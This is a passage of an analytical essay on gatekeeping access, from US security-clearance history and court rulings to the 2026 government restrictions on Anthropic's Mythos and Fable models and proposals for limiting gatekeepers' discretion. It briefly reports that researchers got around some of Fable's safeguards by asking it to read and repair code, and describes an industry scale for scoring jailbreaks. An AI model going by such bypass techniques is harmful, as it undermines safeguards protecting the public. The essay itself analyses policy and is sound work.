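President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of April 1953 applied a security test to every federal job, including jobs with no access to secrets. Agencies had to consider any behaviour or associations suggesting a person was "not reliable or trustworthy". The order also listed "sexual perversion", which officials took to include homosexuality. Some agencies were already dismissing gay employees, and the order gave every agency a reason to. Investigators questioned suspects about their friends and lovers, and many people resigned so that their families wouldn't find out.

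Historians' estimates of how many people lost their jobs run from about 5,000 to tens of thousands. Quiet resignations left little trace, and agencies often recorded some other reason for a departure. Some estimates also stop in the 1950s, while others continue into the 1970s.

Officials justified the policy by citing the risk of blackmail. A Senate committee had endorsed this argument in 1950, relying on the case of Alfred Redl, an Austrian officer who died in 1913. The argument was partly circular, because the threat of dismissal gave blackmailers much of their power. In 1991 Theodore Sarbin, writing for the Defense Department's own personnel security research centre, reported that only six of 117 known American spies since 1945 had been identified as gay, and that none of them had spied because of blackmail. The government had denied many gay people access to secrets, so the small number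 doesn't measure how risky they were. But the absence of blackmail in these six cases undermines the official reason for excluding them.

The courts asked for less evidence than Sarbin did. In the 1980s the Defense Department still put applicants it knew to be gay through a longer investigation. High Tech Gays, a group of Silicon Valley workers, sued DISCO, the office that handled contractors' clearances, and won in federal district court in 1987. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the ruling in *High Tech Gays v. DISCO* (1990). It held that the policy needed only a rational basis, and found one in evidence that the Soviet KGB tried to recruit gay people. On this reasoning, the KGB's beliefs about gay people were enough to justify extra scrutiny, whether or not those beliefs were true.

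President Clinton's 1995 order forbade discrimination based on sexual orientation in granting security clearances and barred adjudicators from drawing any inference from orientation alone. The blackmail theory had lasted 45 years, mostly because nobody with power over the rule had to test it. Designers of an AI gate should have evidence that a trait predicts misuse before they treat it as a warning sign.

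### One file on Oppenheimer, two decisions

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. His wife, his brother and several friends had been Communists. In 1943 he waited months to report that a friend had raised the possibility of passing information to the Soviet Union, and then lied to security officers about it. This was a legitimate worry, but the Atomic Energy Commission kept his clearance in force after reviewing his FBI file in 1947, then revoked it in 1954 largely on the same facts.

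By then Oppenheimer had argued against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the Commission's new chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted him out. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. Before the hearing, the three members of the review board studied the FBI file with the Commission's lawyer, while Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance to read it.

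The board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The Commission then voted four to one against him, a day before his consulting contract, and his clearance with it, would have expired. Its main opinion cited "fundamental defects" in his character and expressly did not rely on his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

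In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision against Oppenheimer because the Commission had broken its own rules. By then he had been dead for 55 years, and she didn't decide whether he should have had a clearance. A rule against reopening an approved case without new facts would probably have helped him more. An AI company could adopt the same rule for members who have passed its vetting.

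### What the data show about race and birthplace

Piquado and colleagues at RAND concluded that nobody could "definitively" determine whether the modern process treats Black applicants worse, because the necessary racial data were missing. Lo and colleagues got round this by matching clearance records with personnel files, which do include race, for 976,858 sailors, marines, civilian employees and contractors. As far as they knew, nobody had done this for any federal vetting programme before. The table shows some of their results. The last two groups include only service members.

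| Group | People up for a decision | Received a statement of reasons | Refused or revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 220,898 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Black | 56,177 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 42,858 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 28,799 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Native American | 5,288 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Born in Africa | 2,155 | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Born in a Muslim-majority country | 696 | 1.1% | 0.4% |

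The larger groups are big enough to rule out a wide racial gap in the Navy's final decisions. Lo and colleagues attribute this to standard procedures, legal review, and adjudicators who mostly never meet the applicant. They also suggest that military recruiting had already removed many people with debts or drug offences. If so, any unfairness at that earlier stage wouldn't appear in these figures.

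The one exception they reported was that Native American women had 21.5% higher odds than white women of some adverse outcome, a category that includes suspensions and security incident reports. The result was statistically significant only because the team tested for a difference in one direction. The usual two-sided 95% confidence interval ran from 4% lower odds to 53% higher, so the difference may well be due to chance.

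The figures for people born abroad support much weaker conclusions. Adjudicators refused or revoked eligibility for only three of the 696 service members born in Muslim-majority countries. With numbers that small, the true rate could be more than double the average and the study would probably have missed it. The study also didn't record whether people had relatives abroad, which is the main concern of the guideline on foreign influence. The guideline has a real purpose, because a foreign government can threaten a relative, but it inevitably burdens recent immigrants and their children more. Andy Kim, now a US senator, has said that when he was a State Department official, the department barred him from working on Korea, although he hadn't asked to. The department stopped attaching such restrictions to clearances in 2023.

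Lo and colleagues had no data on sexual orientation and did not examine how long cases took or how appeals turned out. Their table therefore counts a Black engineer who gets her clearance a year later than a white colleague as an equal success. Outcomes also hardly varied with age, or between sailors and contractors, which is surprising because debts, drug use and arrests presumably do. That is a reason to repeat the study in the Army, the Air Force and the intelligence agencies before relying on it.

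*A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023) suggested getting better data by letting applicants volunteer their race, sexual orientation and other details in a survey that adjudicators never see. An AI company could do the same with its applicants.

### Greene, Egan and the case for deference

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy revoked his clearance because of alleged links to Communists. He couldn't see what informants had said about him or question them. He lost his job and later worked as a draftsman for about a quarter of his old salary.

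The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) on the narrow ground that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a procedure that stopped people from confronting their accusers. The Court didn't decide whether the Constitution would allow such a procedure. In response, Eisenhower issued a new order in 1960 that gave contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing and, with exceptions for secret informants, a chance to question witnesses. Neither the ruling nor the order gave anyone a right to a clearance.

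The Navy let Thomas Egan respond before refusing him a security clearance over his criminal record, and he lost his job at a naval submarine base as a result. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of that refusal. The Court called a clearance decision an attempt to predict behaviour, and thought it "not reasonably possible" for an outside body without expertise to review that prediction.

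There are good reasons for this deference. A mistaken approval may lead to deaths, and the government can't undo it. Explaining a refusal openly might expose an informant or an intelligence source. Courts also have no obvious standard for how much risk is too much. An AI company could make a similar argument when it expels a user, since a precise account of what its monitors detected would help the next attacker.

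But deference leaves nobody outside the agency to correct its mistakes. Adjudicators also have more reason to avoid clearing a future spy than to avoid rejecting a good engineer, because only the first mistake can lead to an inquiry. Internal quality control has been weak too. GAO's *Government-wide Personnel Security Clearance Process*, a summary by Congress's auditors, found that the executive branch had set no measures to ensure the quality of investigations and decisions and had concentrated on clearing a backlog, which stood at about 565,000 cases in February 2019.

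Later rulings extended *Egan* to the courts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) traces how the D.C. Circuit, its appeals court, separated the merits of a clearance decision from the method used to reach it. Under *Lee v. Garland* (2024), judges won't review the merits even if the employee says the decision violated the Constitution. But they will hear a complaint about the method. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit let employees challenge questions that they said invaded their privacy and forced them to incriminate themselves. In 2012 it allowed a discrimination claim alleging that a colleague had triggered a security review by knowingly reporting false information.

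### The revocations of 2025

President Trump began his second term by revoking the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a letter in 2020 suggesting that Russia might be behind a news story about Hunter Biden's laptop. In March 2025 he ordered agencies to end access to classified information for another group, which included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Liz Cheney, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* reports that the administration revoked the clearances of 37 more officials in August.

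Former officials often keep a clearance so that their successors can consult them, and a president can reasonably decide to stop consulting them. President Biden had cut off Trump's own intelligence briefings in 2021. Losing access is much more serious for someone who needs it to earn a living.

Trump's orders against four law firms, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, affected many such people. Each firm had represented or hired people he considered opponents. The orders suspended the clearances of all the firms' lawyers, restricted their access to federal buildings, and required government contractors to disclose any dealings with the firms. According to The Texas Lawbook, Paul Clement, who represented the firms, told the appeals court that some of those who lost clearances were about to serve as military reserve officers.

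In April Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the federal cybersecurity agency until Trump dismissed him in 2020 for vouching for the security of that year's election. Trump also ordered an investigation of Krebs's time in office and suspended any clearances held by employees of SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. On the same day he suspended the clearance of Miles Taylor, a former official who had criticised Trump anonymously in a newspaper article and a book, as CyberScoop reported.

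The administration never publicly explained why it had targeted SentinelOne (Satter, 2025, *Ex-CISA chief Chris Krebs leaving SentinelOne following Trump pressure*). The company said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, so the direct damage was small. But Krebs left within a week to fight the investigation (Axios, 2025, *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe*), and other employers could see that they might be punished for hiring a critic. An AI company would give employers the same warning if it suspended a whole security firm because one employee had published something embarrassing.

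### Zaid's case and the appeals

The lawyer Mark Zaid has represented whistleblowers and intelligence employees for decades, including the official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" and suggested he might be guilty of treason. Zaid was on the March list, and agencies revoked his clearance without any of the usual steps. They then refused to let him see a complaint he had helped a client file, and he had to turn new clients away.

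In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government not to apply the March memorandum to Zaid while the case continued. He found that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the only reason for the revocation, and that it had probably violated Zaid's freedom of speech, his right to a fair procedure, and his clients' right to choose their lawyer. The memorandum cited the "national interest" but never mentioned national security. Four other judges of the same court had already ruled for the law firms.

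Zaid could sue because the agencies had skipped the individual assessment. If an adjudicator had signed a short finding that he was unreliable, the government could have argued that *Lee* barred even a free speech claim. A government that wants to punish a critic therefore has a reason to conduct a perfunctory individual assessment first. Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al* reported in January 2026 that the administration would obey the injunction but had not ruled out that agencies might revoke his clearance again for new reasons.

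The government appealed, arguing that the Constitution gives the executive branch alone the power to decide who sees national secrets (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*, 2026). At a hearing in the D.C. Circuit in May, a government lawyer said under questioning that courts could not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, even if the reason was the person's race or religion, or a refusal to pay the president a $1 million bribe (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026).

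Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* said a decision was expected within weeks of that hearing. A lawyer quoted in the article thought the clearance suspensions were among the parts of the orders the government had the best chance of saving, and one of the three judges doubted whether precedent allowed the court to rule on them at all. Anyone relying on the rulings for Zaid and the firms would need to check them against the appeals court's decision.

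In a dispute over dismissals rather than clearances, courts again enforced a procedure without judging anyone's fitness. The CIA and ODNI had fired intelligence officers because of their assignments on diversity and accessibility. In July 2026 a divided appeals court upheld an order requiring that the officers be allowed to appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*.

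Researchers whom an AI company expels have less protection than Zaid had. The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms give them "sole discretion" and include no particular procedure that a court could enforce. Researchers could have more protection where the government itself decides who may use a model.

### Whether vetting catches spies

Defenders of the clearance system can cite cases where it worked. Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who had taken $70,000 from Chinese intelligence, applied to join the CIA in 2007 and hid his contacts and payments. The agency found him out during the application process, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. In 1995 Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, did badly on routine polygraph tests, which helped start the investigation that exposed him as a spy for Russia. Vetting may also deter some people from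 applying, though nobody can count them.

The failures were much more damaging. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the Soviet Union the names of Soviet citizens secretly working for the United States, and at least ten of them were executed. He passed two polygraph tests while spying. Robert Hanssen spied on the FBI from within for much of his career, and the bureau never polygraphed him. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985, and she worked there for 16 years before her arrest. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the anthrax case was the same kind of failure in biology.

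These cases show that approval is weak evidence about what someone will do later. Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years before he offered secrets to the Soviet embassy in 1985, so no entry test could have detected that plan. But the cases don't prove that vetting is useless. Spies inside an agency nearly always hold clearances, because they need them to reach the secrets. To judge the system fairly, one would need to know how many rejected applicants would have become spies if approved.

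His behaviour afterwards should have given him away sooner. He paid more than half a million dollars in cash for a house while earning a government salary of about $70,000, but nobody followed this up properly for years. An AI company that logs its members' requests can act sooner. If a member tries to break into the computer systems of a hospital she has no permission to test, the company can expel her for that without judging whether she is reliable.

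## Sharing the decision with government: the 2026 restrictions on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two strongest models. The ban applied regardless of how a person had used the models, unlike a company's decision to expel a member for attacking a hospital. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the restriction 18 days later, but it still has a say in who gets new models first, under rules it hasn't published.

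### From an objection in April to an order in June

Anthropic wanted to raise the number of organisations using Mythos from about 50 to about 120. In late April the Wall Street Journal, citing an unnamed official, reported that the White House was against this. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* relays two reasons. Officials feared misuse, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own service. The second reason concerns the government's interests as a customer. An official who relies on a scarce tool at work and also decides who else may use it has a conflict of interest, much like a dentist on a dental board.

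Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In March a federal court temporarily blocked the label and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government would choose together. The order expressly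 did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. After Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused (cited in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence as verbal and the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and repair it.

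Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos or Fable and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models (Reuters, in Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic said he gave no specifics.

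### Exclusion by nationality

The ban covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a rule might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The select agent rules for pathogens exclude visitors from a handful of countries, but this order made no distinction by country or occupation.

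Americans lost access only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, advises developers and their customers to consider controls for doing so. Such controls would have kept Fable available to Americans in June, but they would also make the next ban easier to impose, since fewer voters would notice it. Governments are likely to find other uses for identity checks designed for safety.

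On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The letter named them in an annex and also covered their foreign employees, so access now depended on affiliation rather than nationality. An Indian engineer at a listed company could use the model again, but a British hospital could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and nobody has published the criteria for getting on it.

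Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users got it back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the official testers, and a large amount of computing power. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for access because Anthropic was still discussing it with officials.

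### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. News reports described these partners as approved by the government, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with officials. OpenAI kept the decision over who got access only if it was informing officials rather than seeking their approval. It added that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", a remark quoted in Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

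Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the GPT-5.6 restriction as an answer to whether Washington had singled Anthropic out. It is only a partial answer, because the government treated the two companies differently. OpenAI received a request before its launch, and its chosen partners could use the model in the meantime. Anthropic received a legal order three days after its launch and lost every customer for the two models.

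### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets its export bureau privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, it had never before used export controls to govern access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted all foreigners. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

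Even if the models are controlled technology, Commerce must show that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses them. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count as an export. But an ordinary user sends a prompt, receives an answer and never sees the weights. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

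The government could reply that access is a slow form of release, because a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that a conversation with a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because a rival could use enough of them to copy the model.

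Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to Commerce. An answer that helps someone attack a network might itself be controlled technology. This would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because it thought existing law had a gap.

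A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. Courts tend to defer to the executive on security, so the case would have been hard to win even if the essay's reading of the regulations is right.

### What a statutory licence would have provided

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review dangerous models before release and explains how such a review differs from a favour. The table compares her proposals with the two June documents.

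| Safeguard | Executive order, 2 June | Commerce letter, 12 June | De Mooy's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Classified threshold | None published | Public list of the capabilities that trigger review |
| Reasons | No duty to give any | A general risk of military intelligence use | Written explanation, with narrow redactions |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days' early access, with no rule for what follows | "Until further notice" | Fixed maximum, then release unless the government invokes a legal power |
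| Remedy | No enforceable rights | Anthropic could apply for licences | Appeal to a different government authority |

Secrecy about the tests doesn't require secrecy about the threshold. For decades, De Mooy notes, export rules have published the length of encryption key or the computer performance that requires a licence, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. The EU's AI Office also has power to demand access to models and evaluate them, but under published articles of a statute, a contrast that RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls the heart of the matter. (RUSI is a British defence think tank.)

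Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it. S&P Global (2026) reports that the State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. Commerce could therefore impose the restriction with fewer agencies involved than would normally review an application for a licence under it.

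The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, and within days it said it would keep the framework secret, as De Mooy noted at the time. On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government offices for the framework's contents, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops a company from sharing a model with a foreign government (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare).

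Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that a developer may legally release a model without approval but has good reason not to try. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. The best evidence for it is Kessler's statement to Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. Anthropic had also let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and this cooperation did not protect it. But no published rule requires approval, and as long as the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell what happens to a company that declines.

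### Company or state as gatekeeper

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, told Axios that AI should separate the referee from the players, as sport does. A company earns money from launching a model but doesn't pay for the damage if someone uses it to attack a power station. Officials may know from intelligence what foreign hackers are attempting, which no company can learn by testing its own model. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's directors. Anthropic itself wants a statutory process that lets the government block unsafe releases.

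Voters can't punish a decision they never hear about, and intelligence is of little use to an agency that lacks people who understand the models. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in remarks carried by PYMNTS that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Conner imagines a president who secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the published rules would prevent or reveal it.

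Others would leave the decision with the company. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that giving agencies first access would in effect require government sign-off. Anthropic's engineers know the model best and can make a targeted fix for a specific flaw, as they did with the new classifier. Because companies compete, a researcher whom Anthropic refuses can also try OpenAI, an option she would not have under a national ban.

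Yet Anthropic was judging how serious a flaw was in its own newly launched product. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that companies' commercial incentives create pressure to finish any pre-release check quickly. Competition also protects applicants only while several companies have comparable models and admit people on different terms. It gave applicants very little protection in late June, when officials were limiting the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

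A third group distrusts both gatekeepers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions put a few companies and agencies in charge and divert money from fixing software, and that open models will catch up within a year anyway. RUSI worries about pressure on the companies. A developer that negotiates alone has little leverage, especially when trusted-partner status may be worth a lot in government contracts. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, so open hostility from Washington could have been expensive.

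The reply to Stimson is that a temporary restriction allows time for repairs. Stimson's article concedes that such a restriction may have been right for Mythos. RUSI proposed a shared standard that companies could cite when officials pressure them, and work on one has begun. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. But these companies would be grading flaws in their own and each other's products, so the scale needs an independent judge as much as the dental board did.

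For users abroad, the main worry is dependence. Schoemaker, in *The Off-Switch Problem*, observes that a start-up can pay for a model, build it into a service, train its staff and still lose it overnight because of a decision in a country where it has no vote. Schoemaker thinks most countries would waste money trying to own every layer of the technology, and would rather governments required that customers can switch providers easily. Easy switching would have helped in June, when Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models stayed online, but it would help less with a capability that only one or two American companies have.

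Toner prefers a technically capable agency working alongside outside audits and legal liability. She would have it assess each company's most capable models every quarter, released or not, because thieves or employees can misuse an unreleased model. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the government lacks proportionate remedies. In Fable's case, such remedies might have let Commerce order Anthropic to block the reported technique within a week while leaving everything else running.

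### Capture, caution or neither

There is good reason to suspect capture. A court had already found that one department was probably punishing Anthropic for its opinions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Anthropic later found in tests that even its small Haiku model could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

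There are also good reasons to think officials were simply cautious. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that stood to lose money from the shutdown. Fable had been out for only three days, and officials could not yet know how far the technique would reach. They lifted the controls in less than three weeks, once Anthropic had blocked the technique, although they could have kept them in place if they had wanted to ruin the company. In the meantime, they also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon, to hold back its own model.

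Neither explanation accounts for everything. Concern about the flaw doesn't explain why officials imposed a worldwide ban at 90 minutes' notice when cheaper models had the same flaw, and hostility to Anthropic doesn't explain why the ban lasted only two weeks. Most likely, officials were alarmed, had no procedure for a case like this, and used the fastest legal instrument available against a company they already disliked. The public evidence doesn't establish capture, though the dislike may have affected how much benefit of the doubt they gave Anthropic.

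Records the government already has could settle much of this. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, requested several of them on 18 June and asked which evaluations supported the order, whether Commerce had put other models through the same tests, and when it first raised its concerns with Anthropic. Kessler said that Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, makes the government's assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later judged Fable's original safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. The security explanation would be much harder to believe if they had told Lutnick so before 12 June, but the order would look far more reasonable if they had told him that the technique exposed something new.

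The terms of the settlement would be just as informative, because a demand for a better classifier would fit a safety concern, while a demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use would not. The more than 100 approved organisations should also be compared with those that asked for access and were left off, to see whether security needs explain the choices better than political donations or friendships do. Finally, the dates on which each company submits a model and gets clearance would show whether politically favoured firms wait less than others with equally capable models. Publishing those dates would not help an attacker.

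## Limiting the gatekeeper's discretion: rules that have been tried

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick chose which organisations could regain access to Mythos, he didn't have to publish criteria, give reasons or hear appeals. Legislatures and courts have imposed these duties on other gatekeepers, often after a scandal. Each rule helps prevent some forms of capture but can fail in its own way.

### Permits that officials must grant

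Until 2022, American states had two kinds of law on carrying a concealed handgun. In 43 states, anyone who met the listed conditions, such as a minimum age and a clean background check, had a right to a permit or didn't need one. In six others, including New York and California, officials could also demand a good reason. New York called this "proper cause", and its courts took it to mean a special need for self-protection, which applicants couldn't show just by living in a dangerous neighbourhood.

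Some officials sold approvals. In New York City, Alex Lichtenstein, a member of a volunteer neighbourhood patrol, bribed officers in the police department's licence division to approve his customers' applications. He told one officer he had obtained about 150 licences. Prosecutors said one customer had been the subject of at least four domestic violence complaints, including one about a threat to kill. A judge sentenced Lichtenstein to 32 months in prison in 2017, and several officers pleaded guilty.

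In Santa Clara County, California, prosecutors said that managers of a security company had agreed to give $90,000 to support Sheriff Laurie Smith's re-election in return for permits. In November 2022, days after Smith resigned, a jury in a civil trial found that she had favoured prominent applicants and neglected applications from ordinary residents.

Fixed criteria make this trade much less profitable, because people who qualify have no reason to pay. But they don't stop an official from selling a permit to someone who doesn't meet them. Illinois had a fixed test for truck drivers, but employees there still took bribes to pass people who couldn't drive.

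In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the proper-cause rule violated a constitutional right to carry a gun for self-defence. The majority left the other system in place because its permits depended on "narrow, objective, and definite standards", but warned that long waits or very high fees could also violate the right.

Officials soon regained discretion in other ways. New York's new law kept a requirement of "good moral character" and added an interview and four character references, and a federal appeals court refused to strike down the character requirement as a whole. In 2025 the Justice Department sued the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, alleging that it had approved only two of nearly 4,000 applications for new permits over about 15 months. The department blamed a staff shortage. Officials who can't refuse a qualified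 applicant can still delay the application, so binding criteria need to come with an enforceable deadline.

Binding rules also admit people whom a careful examiner would have rejected. Lichtenstein's customer with the four complaints might have met every condition in a state that counted only convictions. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues (2023) found that gun assaults rose by about 9.5% on average in the decade after states began granting a permit to anyone who met set conditions. Gun assaults were higher where people with violent misdemeanour convictions could qualify. The choice of conditions therefore matters, as does the loss of discretion, though states that changed their laws may have differed in other ways.

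An examiner with doubts may also approve an applicant because refusing is harder to justify. Police in England must grant a shotgun certificate unless the applicant would endanger the public. A member of Durham police's licensing staff noted Michael Atherton's history of domestic incidents and wrote that they wanted to refuse him, but asked whether there was enough information to do so. Atherton got the certificate, and on New Year's Day 2012 he shot three women dead and then killed himself.

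Colorado's law is a compromise under which the sheriff must issue a permit to anyone who qualifies, but may refuse if documented past behaviour suggests that the applicant is likely to be dangerous. An AI company could likewise admit any incident responder or code reviewer who meets its published conditions, unless it records specific evidence against that person. It would need more discretion to refuse applicants for exploit development or high-risk virology, because admitting the wrong person could do far more harm.

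### Researchers vetted by an outside regulator

Even clear criteria have limited use if the person applying them gains by refusing people. Federal examiners solved this problem for Southern voters by taking over registration from local officials. Social media companies had a similar conflict of interest when academics asked for data that might embarrass the companies.

*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) examined how four companies handled such requests between 2018 and 2024. Reddit approved roughly 34% of applications and required its staff to review papers before publication. Most of the projects TikTok approved were about user behaviour or the platform's benefits, which may reflect either biased selection or what researchers proposed. All four companies gave commercial partners extensive access, so privacy was probably not their only reason for restricting academics.

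The EU's Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, gives researchers two routes to data under Article 40. For public data, researchers apply directly to the platform, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes stalled requests and inconsistent forms in that route's first year. For non-public data, such as the results of a platform's internal experiments, a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator vets the researcher. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision.

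The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of relevant commercial interests, disclose her funding, and promise to publish her results free of charge. She must also explain why she needs the data and how she will protect it. The coordinator has 80 working days either to send the platform a formal request for the data or to tell her why it won't. It can take longer when justified, but must give her the reason and a new date.

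Under the Act, the platform then has 15 days to object, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Its objection must propose an alternative, and the coordinator rules within another 15 days. The platform's commercial interests may affect how it hands over the data but don't automatically justify a refusal. If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

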